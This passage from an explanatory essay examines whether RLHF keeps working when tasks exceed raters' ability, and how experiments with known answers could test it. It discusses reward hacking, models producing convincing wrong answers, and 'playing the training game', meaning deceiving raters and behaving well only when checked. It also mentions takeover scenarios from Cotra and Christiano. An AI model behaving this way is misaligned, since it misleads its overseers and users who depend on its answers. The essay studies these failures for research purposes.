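# Experiments that test human-feedback training on tasks beyond the raters' competence

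## How training on human ratings works and where raters fall short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a second model that predicts their ratings, score highly. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to language models that summarise text and follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT. RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, a person who could not define a good summary can still say which of two summaries is better.

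Training on human ratings makes the result depend on the raters' judgement. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether a model trained on problems its raters cannot judge would keep getting better at the work or only get better at looking right. Experiments can test this on tasks where the experimenter knows the correct answer and the raters do not.

### The procedure

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the policy, the model that developers want to improve. The classic example is InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that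 could only continue a given text. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a starting model that responded to requests. The contractors then worked as raters, ranking four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The second step turns these comparisons into a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The scores translate into preferences by a fixed rule:

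$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater prefers A, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. Those choices are the only information about quality used at this stage. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score.

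In the third step the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ the total reward

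$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which the policy now produces the output, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability for the same output, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start loses about $3\beta$ points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those that the reward model met in its own training.

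It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Anthropic researchers, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), set its coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer receives no penalty if the starting model already gave it as often as the policy does.

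The InstructGPT reward models imitated raters fairly well. They predicted the choices of raters whose comparisons they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Both figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the raters were right. RLHF did improve accuracy where raters could check an answer. On tasks whose answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

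### Three rewards and how they come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. The human reward is the verdict raters give under ordinary working limits. The training reward is a reward model's prediction of that verdict, or the output of another automatic substitute for raters. The policy learns only from the training reward.

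Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the largest sum of consecutive entries in a list of numbers. The policy writes a program that adds up every positive number. A rater tries it on 1, 2, 3 and gets 6, then on −2, 3, 4 and gets 7. Both answers are correct, so she approves the program. The experimenter has thirty further tests, each with a negative number between two positive ones, and the program fails them all. On 4, −10, 3, for example, it returns 7, but the correct answer is 4. The true reward is 0, the human reward is 1, and a reward model that has learned to predict this rater's judgments gives a score close to 1.

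Real raters check about this much. In a pilot for their study of time-limited raters, Wen and colleagues found that people judging code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark supplied about 34 per problem.

If the policy sometimes writes the correct program and sometimes the shortcut, and both pass the rater's two tests, the reward favours neither. But if attempts at the correct program are longer and more likely to contain mistakes that even a simple test catches, the shortcut earns more on average. Training then makes the shortcut more common, even without any intention to deceive.

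The reward model can also predict ratings incorrectly. For example, it may give a high score to neatly commented code that crashes as soon as a rater runs it. Wen and colleagues consider such errors less harmful than the raters' own, because people who see the output can reject it. They also expect a policy to exploit the reward model more easily than it exploits people. The policy receives the reward model's scores directly, while a trick learned from those scores misleads people only if it also works on them. More ratings can help the reward model predict ratings more accurately, but they don't correct a mistake that raters keep making. Both kinds of error allow reward hacking, in which the policy raises its training reward by exploiting errors in that reward instead of doing the task better.

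### Missing knowledge, missing time, missing information

OpenAI researchers wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that ordinary people could no longer reliably assess the output of language models without help.

A rater lacks knowledge when she cannot tell whether an output is right, however long she studies it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives health advice and the analysis of a geopolitical crisis as examples of work that non-specialists cannot reliably assess. The only remedies are to train the rater or replace her with an expert, and neither is possible for work beyond every expert. Casper and colleagues therefore class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, which better practice within the method can ease but not remove.

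A rater lacks time when she could reach the right verdict but has to move on before she does. The rater in the programming example might well have found the bug if given an hour. Casper and colleagues point out that pay per item encourages raters to cut corners, and they consider such lapses tractable. But more time is not always enough. They cite a summarisation study in which raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors.

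A rater lacks information when she does not have the evidence she needs to judge an output. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings of flat images. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, because from that angle raters could not tell hovering from grasping. With a second camera, the same raters would have seen the difference in the same amount of time. The categories overlap in practice, since a rater with three minutes to read a 200-page source in effect lacks most of the information in it.

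Some bad ratings come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a lack of skill. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that raters liked but researchers thought were poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. They responded by giving raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, after which raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers. Researchers who test the limits of raters' competence have to rule out this kind of misunderstanding, or they will mistake the effects of unclear instructions for a lack of skill.

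### When judging is easier than doing

Raters do not need to be able to do a task to judge how well it was done. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Sudoku is a standard example, used in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, because filling the grid takes many attempts but checking a full grid is trivial. A policy can therefore be far better at sudoku than its raters without making their ratings any worse. The important quantity is the competence gap, which is how far the policy's ability on a task exceeds the rater's ability to judge that task.

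Leike and colleagues noted an exception to the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. Judging a bare yes or no is about as hard as answering the question. They argued that asking for an explanation solves this, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This works only if the rater can test the explanation. A policy rewarded for persuasive arguments may also produce them for wrong answers, which makes the rater more confident but no more accurate.

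The difficulty of rating also depends on which verdict the rater has to reach. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. A rater can reject a program after confirming a single bug, but needs some assurance that no bug remains before approving it. The functions a visitor can see on a large website are quick to check, but its security is not, so the essay on verification is only partly right to list such a site among the things that are quick to check. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people overlook vulnerabilities which AI coding assistants introduce.

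Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. A rater can avoid approving bad work by rejecting whatever she cannot check, but she will also reject correct work that she cannot follow. Other tasks have no agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research questions on which human experts are likely to disagree, such as how much a given experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. Experiments that depend on a known answer cannot use such questions.

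### What supplies the reward today

Human comparisons were the main reward signal for InstructGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) documents how much recipes have changed since then. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million preference pairs, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts. In RLVR, a program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made RLVR the central stage of training for its reasoning model R1 and kept preference reward models for a final stage that included general requests.

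Where no automatic check exists, a language model often replaces the human rater. This AI judge picks the better of two outputs or scores one output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that they make the result depend strongly on the quality of the judge. AI judges are appealing largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. But AI labels have not fully replaced human ones. Companies treat human data as a competitive advantage, and some researchers have had success sending the hard cases to people and the rest to models.

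The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematics and code have automatic checks, while creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents rely on reward models and AI judges. The scores from these models and judges remain proxies for what developers want.

| Source of the reward | How the score arises | Typical error |
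|---|---|---|
| Human raters | People compare or grade outputs | They approve faults that they cannot detect |
| Reward model | A model predicts what raters would choose | It copies raters' mistakes and adds its own on unfamiliar outputs |
| AI judge | A language model grades outputs, often against written criteria | It repeats the same bias and may share the policy's blind spots |
| Ground-truth training | A program compares outputs with known answers | Its tests may be incomplete |

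In an experiment on raters, ground-truth training is the comparison run, which shows what the same policy could have learned from a correct reward. Not every automatic check provides ground truth. A program that ran only the two easy tests from the earlier example would reward the same faulty code that the rater approved.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Many experiments use an AI judge as the weak rater, because a training run needs more ratings than most research groups could buy from people. The policy in these experiments still trains against a fallible evaluator, but the evaluator's errors may be quite different from those of human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a policy can repeatedly exploit a consistent error.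 It might therefore learn to exploit an AI judge's weakness sooner than it would a weakness in a group of people.

The rule describes ordinary preference data and may not hold on tasks beyond the raters' competence. People who share a misconception err in the same direction. Human raters also have weaknesses that an AI judge may not have to the same degree. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how people favour information that supports their existing beliefs, and how raters may defer too readily to a system they believe knows more than they do. AI judges have other biases, such as the preference for their own outputs that Lambert reports. They are also not reliable substitutes for experts. In the experiments of *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a leading model without special calibration agreed with the expert consensus far less than a calibrated one did, and repeated changes to its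 instructions did not close the gap.

Studies of over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, often use no human raters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual setup, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers replace human feedback with a large "gold" reward model and train a smaller reward model to imitate it. This shows what happens when a reward model predicts its rater's judgments wrongly. But the gold model's score is also the measure of true quality, so the simulated rater is right by definition, and the setup cannot show what a policy learns from raters who approve bad work.

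## What the rival claims about scaling predict

AI researchers often argue about whether RLHF "scales", meaning whether it keeps working as models become more capable. The word covers three different claims:

1. Usefulness: RLHF keeps giving worthwhile gains on tasks that raters can judge.
2. Generalisation: RLHF keeps raising correctness on tasks that raters cannot judge, though by less than ground-truth training would.
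3. Safety: a model trained with RLHF stays safe however capable it becomes.

The usefulness claim can be true even if the safety claim is false. A model that has learned to do good work and one that has learned to win approval may behave identically wherever raters judge accurately. Both earn high ratings, and they differ only where the raters make mistakes.

Several critics of RLHF hold this combination of views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the chapter "IIIc. Superalignment" of *Situational Awareness* that RLHF works very well for giving current systems constraints such as "don't lie", but that it relies on people understanding what the system does. He compared people overseeing far more capable AI to first graders supervising people with several doctorates.

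Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, credits the method with even more. She imagines a company that trains one model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback and automatic scores, and assumes that bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce an AI that advances science on its own. She also assumes, to simplify the argument, not as a forecast, that companies race ahead with only basic precautions. Under these assumptions, she thinks it more likely than not that AI systems take control from humanity. Until then the company would see little wrong, because she expects ordinary safety work to remove most everyday faults, such as prejudiced remarks or the deletion of an entire codebase. Since part of the reward comes from game scores and running code, the model could become more capable than its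 raters even if their ratings no longer taught it anything.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It argued that RLHF, OpenAI's own method, relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't reliably supervise superintelligence, so current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". This conclusion also assumes that models won't learn to do well on tasks nobody supervised. OpenAI left that question open, since the team planned to study how models generalise from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether models generalise in this way.

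### Four predicted failures

People who expect RLHF to break down don't all expect the same thing to happen. Some simple arithmetic helps to keep their predictions apart. Let $c$ be correctness, $t$ the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

The invented figures below show three training runs that start from the same model. All three raise approval from 65% to about 80%.

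| | Correctness | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Answers become more accurate | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Answers become less accurate and more convincing | 40% | 90% | 73% | 80% |

The mildest predicted failure is a stall, in which correctness stops rising near the limit of raters' ability to tell right from wrong. If raters accept correct and wrong answers equally often, so that $t = f$, training doesn't reward a policy for being correct. In the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called this result under-elicitation, meaning that the model has the ability to do better but training doesn't bring it out. He thought human raters had not yet reached that point, because they could usually tell whether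 a response from ChatGPT or Claude was good.

Worse, correctness could fall while approval rises. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, described the general pattern in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works for any goal people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but cannot use the same method to help Bob find out whether he should. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search through far more strategies than people could. In his scenario, police forces would lower complaint counts by suppressing complaints, and legislators would offer "increasingly convincing narratives" in place of solutions. People would notice and repair the measures for a while, until the repairs also became too complicated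 for them.

Christiano's essay is about institutions, not test questions, but in a comment under it he described a case closer to RLHF, in which developers train AI systems to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thinks this would probably stop the systems from killing anyone. He also expects the videos to look fine after things have gone badly wrong, because the facts that would reveal the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

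Approval and correctness can move in opposite directions for two reasons. One is that the raters hold a false belief. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. If the AI discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by denying this. It wouldn't need to be persuasive, because the raters already accept the wrong answer more readily than the right one ($f$ is larger than $t$ in the formula).

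The other reason is that wrong answers become more convincing, which is itself a predicted failure. Suppose a policy's honest attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, and raters accept 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Honest attempts then earn 41% approval. Polished wrong answers that raters accept 60% of the time earn more, even though raters still accept correct answers more often. Raters can be misled, and training on approval rewards whatever misleads them, a weakness that Casper and colleagues class as fundamental. They note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings.

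A model's mistakes can become more convincing, and so harder to catch, even as it answers more questions correctly each year. Users who depend on noticing those mistakes could be worse off despite the model's higher average score.

### Good behaviour where someone checks

Stalls, falling correctness and convincing errors can all arise without the model being aware that it is in training. The fourth predicted failure, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", requires that awareness. The model does what looks best to its raters and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever that earns more reward.

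Cotra argues that an AI able to do machine learning research will understand that people are rating it and will know a good deal about their biases. The raters make systematic mistakes, so in some training episodes deception earns a higher reward than honesty. Training favours the policy with the highest total reward, so complete honesty can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if there is no episode in which the model could tell that deceiving its raters would earn more reward. She thinks that removing every such episode would take extraordinary caution, clever training schemes, or both.

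She also considers several obvious remedies in the *Appendices*. One is to have better-informed people check the ratings. In her caricature of this idea, an AI talks to third graders while sixth graders rate its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders rate it, and so on. The hope is that the AI learns always to be honest, because someone wiser may be watching. Cotra replies that a capable AI would know the series has to end, and could behave as if the best available raters were watching every time. Another remedy is to use raters with many different outlooks so that their errors cancel out. She thinks this would make the AI less sure who was rating it, and so perhaps less manipulative. But it could still pick up clues about the rater, and tricks like flattery work on almost everyone.

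Christiano reached a similar worry through a different argument. An influence-seeking policy would do well in training because that is how it gains influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, the policy's best strategy is to seem nice. He wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such a policy. In 2023, defending his years of work on RLHF, he called the emergence of deceptive models an open empirical question and said the existing arguments could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He also pointed out that nearly all the arguments against RLHF apply only to models beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond.

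Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more confident. In *AGI ruin* (2022) he argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a system that learns to predict ratings as well as possible will learn the errors too. It will correctly predict high scores for outputs that cause people to make mistakes, and a powerful system that maximises those scores will produce such outputs deliberately. He also argues that this system can choose behaviour that misleads anyone inspecting it, so observation alone cannot reveal what it is trying to do.

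### How long judging stays easy

The best-known reply is that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. Leike gave this as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and he applied it to alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what its developers intend. Another reason was that developers need only align a system slightly better than they are at alignment research, which can then help them align the next one. Leike's plan therefore doesn't depend on the safety claim, because RLHF could fail at some high level of capability as long as it works long enough to produce its replacement.

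In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discussed further exceptions to the principle that judging work is easier than doing it. For example, signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. He replied that judging only needs to be easier for the work people want from AI, and he claimed that this is true of academic research.

In a discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader objected that training AI to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimise for it. A journal referee may be good at spotting weak papers by human scientists but much worse at spotting weak papers produced after thousands of rounds of training to get past referees. Another reader replied that nobody knows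 how large the effect would be for alignment research. The first reader is right that a reviewer's record on ordinary work cannot settle the matter, but an experiment could measure the size of the effect.

Cotra accepts that asking the model to justify its answers would probably work in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations can settle a question with little effort. It would help less in economics or policy, where even rigorous studies often support several conclusions.

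Even if Leike is right that research is easier to judge than to do, that only delays the point at which tasks exceed the raters' competence. We still wouldn't know what RLHF does after that point.

### Learning past the raters' mistakes

A more direct defence of the generalisation claim is that a model can learn what raters meant to reward and ignore their mistakes. In his 2024 talk, Leike called the extreme version the "RLHF YOLO" story, in which developers collect a lot of ratings, train on them and hope for the best. This might work if the model learned human values from a limited number of preferences. Leike said he was sceptical but wanted to see the experiment.

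Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes their claim that instilling human values in an AI will be easy even if it thinks too fast for people to supervise directly. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose has explained that the argument applies even if future AI doesn't resemble today's language models, provided developers train it by adjusting its internal workings directly rather than through the rewards and punishments people use on one another.

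*Some quick thoughts* replies that RLHF produces systems whose outputs make raters click the thumbs-up button, and that a smart system that does this may not be one the raters would want. Direct access to a model's internals makes training more precise, but the ratings still determine what the model is trained to do.

Suppose raters judge 90% of answers correctly. A policy could learn "give the correct answer" or "give the answer the rater will accept". The two rules agree on most of the training data, but the ratings favour the second on the remaining 10%. Optimists expect the model to learn the first rule anyway because it is simpler or more natural for the model, while Yudkowsky's point about compact errors implies that the second is hardly more complicated. Cotra thinks it is risky to assume that training will be powerful enough to create a transformative AI yet too weak to find a strategy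 that predictably gets higher ratings.

The optimists' case is easier to make for random errors than for misconceptions that raters share. Experiments on faulty labels give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* reported that a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5's level, including on problems that the weaker model got wrong. Leike said that strong models trained this way barely outperformed their weak supervisors at predicting human preferences, the task closest to RLHF. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but he called it reasoning by analogy because people are not small language models.

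Leike also argued that solving the stall would be a large step towards solving deception. If misbehaviour is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch a policy of similar size. This again applies the principle that judging is easier than doing, with an AI as the judge, and the same objection applies if the policy is trained against the monitor.

More recent work has narrowed the disagreement. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products that optimised for user feedback. They doubt that the evidence shows how far those incentives take effect in standard RLHF, which uses paid annotators. Both sides recognise the incentive but disagree about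 whether it is strong enough to change what ordinary training produces. This is not a dispute between believers in RLHF and its critics, since Carroll also contributed to the survey by Casper and colleagues.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, argues that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that the problem is still unsolved. One commenter replied that developers have no models reliably smarter than people to test their methods on, but do have smart, well-aligned models that can monitor the next generation.

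### The predicted curves

The table describes what an experiment should find under each position as the competence gap widens, with ground-truth training as the comparison. The arguments for these positions are mostly in words, so the curves are inferences from them.

| Prediction | Correctness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Close to ground-truth training while the gap is small; no prediction for a wide gap | Rises with correctness |
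| Generalisation | Keeps rising, but stays below ground-truth training | Rises more slowly, and may drop below correctness |
| Stall | Levels off near the raters' ability while ground-truth training continues to improve | Levels off |
| Correctness falls | Drops, possibly below the starting model | Keeps rising |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | May rise, stay level or fall | Higher than correctness can explain, because the false positive rate rises |
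| The model behaves well only where checked | High on tasks it expects someone to check, lower on the rest | High on both |
| Safety | No particular curve | No particular curve |

An approval rate lower than the share of correct answers would be an encouraging sign for the generalisation claim. If a policy learns to solve problems that its raters misunderstand, they will reject some of its correct answers. For example, if 90% of its answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they will approve only 76% overall. A policy that had learned to satisfy those raters would probably stop giving the correct answers they reject.

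The generalisation claim can't be tested properly until its supporters say how much of the performance gap they expect RLHF to recover. Suppose a policy answers 50% of questions correctly before training and 90% after ground-truth training. If RLHF brings it to 80%, the performance gap recovered is 75%. If it reaches 54%, the figure is 10%. Someone who predicts gains "at a discount" could claim to be right in both cases, though the second looks much more like a stall. Predictions of an eventual collapse are also hard to test if they don't specify how far the task must exceed the raters' competence, because a supporter can answer any good result by saying that the raters weren't weak enough.

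Testing the prediction about approval-seeking requires measuring correctness both on tasks where the model has reason to expect a check and on tasks where it doesn't. If every question looks like a test, a model that behaves well only when observed will produce the same curves as an honest one.

### Predictions that known answers cannot refute

The safety claim covers every level of capability, so a single serious failure would refute it, but no number of successes could establish it. The opposite claim is that RLHF will fail at some level that no model has reached. No experiment with known answers could refute this claim, because a good result at today's level is compatible with failure at a higher one.

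The pessimists have reasons for expecting such a delay. Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. For example, a model cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it might succeed. Christiano's scenario presents a different difficulty, because it involves facts that humans can't comprehend, so nobody has the correct answers to compare with the model's.

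Cotra wrote in the *Appendices* that few simple experiments could change her mind, because the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. She compared researchers to aliens who try to learn whether humans will conquer them by experimenting on mice. But she described a type of result that would count. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, then design training that rewards using it. Before running the training, they would predict the specific thing the model will do instead, and they would have to be right many times in different domains.

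Researchers could apply Cotra's test to RLHF with raters whose mistakes they know. They would show that a policy can recognise and exploit those mistakes, reward it for doing so, and predict in advance that it will give correct answers anyway. A policy's failure to exploit the mistakes would not be enough, since training might just not have found that strategy yet.

Yudkowsky allows that researchers might deliberately produce some of the later problems early and learn from them, though he doubts they would foresee all the dangerous ones. Experimenters can test part of his argument on today's models without such foresight. If training on ratings teaches a model the raters' systematic errors, its wrong answers should increasingly match the raters' particular false beliefs.

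## Choosing tasks whose answers the raters do not know

Comparing approval with correctness requires tasks on which the experimenter can tell right from wrong and the raters often can't. A suitable task meets four conditions:

- The experimenter has an answer she can trust.
- The policy has room to improve.
- The raters do better than chance but fall well short of perfect.
- The policy receives enough information to find the right answer.

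### How a bad task spoils the result

Errors in the answer key can make it look as if training has made wrong answers more convincing, which is one of the predicted failures. Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones throughout training, and the key marks one correct answer in ten as wrong. If 500 of a policy's 1,000 answers are correct, the key marks 550 as wrong, and the raters accept 245 of those, or 45%. If training raises the number of correct answers to 900, the key marks 190 as wrong, and the raters accept 121 of those, or 64%. The measured false positive rate rises by 19 points even though the raters are as accurate as before, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

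An experiment can't measure what feedback teaches a policy that has no room to improve. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, switched to an older model for one mathematics test, partly because a newer one scored so close to the maximum that the differences they wanted to measure would have shrunk. A task can also be too hard, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce correct answers that the policy never produces. Training the policy on ground-truth rewards exposes both problems. If correctness doesn't improve even then, a lack of improvement under RLHF isn't evidence about the raters.

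Memorised answers cause a similar problem, because a policy that remembers the solution may score well whatever the raters teach it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cited growing contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, as a reason to stop using this popular programming benchmark.

Perfect raters would turn RLHF into ground-truth training, and raters at chance would provide no information about correctness, so neither would test the disputed claims. Average accuracy can hide both problems, because raters who judge half the questions perfectly and guess on the rest are right 75% of the time without partly understanding any question. Experimenters therefore need to measure raters' accuracy on questions of different difficulty before training starts. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this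 for AI judges by asking leading models to find errors in solutions from medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The scores varied enough that a model that did poorly on one subject could serve as the weak judge of a stronger model on that subject.

Experimenters can legitimately weaken raters by withholding information from them, as long as the policy has the information it needs to answer. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Wen and colleagues' experiment did not meet this condition on its reading task, QuALITY, because it cut most stories too short to settle the question. A policy in that position can only guess, so training can only make its guesses sound better.

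### Where the right answer can come from

| Source of ground truth | What speaks for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | A program can check any number of outputs at almost no cost | Mathematics and physics problems |
| Hidden unit tests | They grade what a program does, however the policy wrote it | Programming |
| Untimed expert consensus | It covers work that no program can check | Medical diagnosis |
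| Planted flaws | The experimenter knows of a definite fault without having to solve the task | Code review |
| Answers that arrive later | Nobody can leak the answer in advance | Forecasts |
| A stronger model | It can grade any output at once | Essays and general requests |

### Answers that a program can check

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. They asked contributors for answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Since one formula can be written in many equivalent ways, they supplied numerical values for the quantities in each problem and graded the resulting numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems and the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, so only the weaker model would have much room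 to improve on this set.

The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected one. As a policy improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the key will be due to errors in the key. An experiment with a very capable policy therefore needs a more carefully prepared key than one with a weak policy, even if the questions are the same.

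Published benchmarks can be much worse. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert questions, and 79% on the 116 left after the reviewers removed the flawed ones. Because the two sets of questions differ, the rise doesn't measure the effect of better grading alone.

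On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had originally been marked as wrong. This finds correct answers that were marked as wrong but misses wrong answers that were marked as correct. An experiment on raters needs to catch both kinds of error, so the experimenter should have a random sample of accepted and rejected answers rechecked by people who don't know what the raters decided or which stage of training each answer came from.

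For programs, hidden unit tests replace reference answers. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, the 2021 paper that introduced the programming benchmark Wen and colleagues used, argues that tests make automatic grading possible even though the space of possible programs is enormous. The benchmark's strictest measure counts a program as correct only if it passes every test.

A program that passes every test may still be wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, reports a manual check of passing programs for 50 problems from the APPS benchmark. About 60% of the programs were wrong, although APPS had an average of 21 tests per problem. The model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the rate for single attempts may be lower. For its own dataset,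 the team generated new tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new test only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output. The new tests and the removal of poorly tested problems cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

Reinforcement learning also makes many attempts, so weak tests can corrupt the comparison run. Experimenters can guard against this by keeping a second, larger set of tests that no training run uses.

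Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks in which models add features to existing software, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others had low coverage, so they let incomplete work pass. Engineers judged low coverage to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so at least some of their passes must come from broken ones.

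### Right answers from bad reasoning

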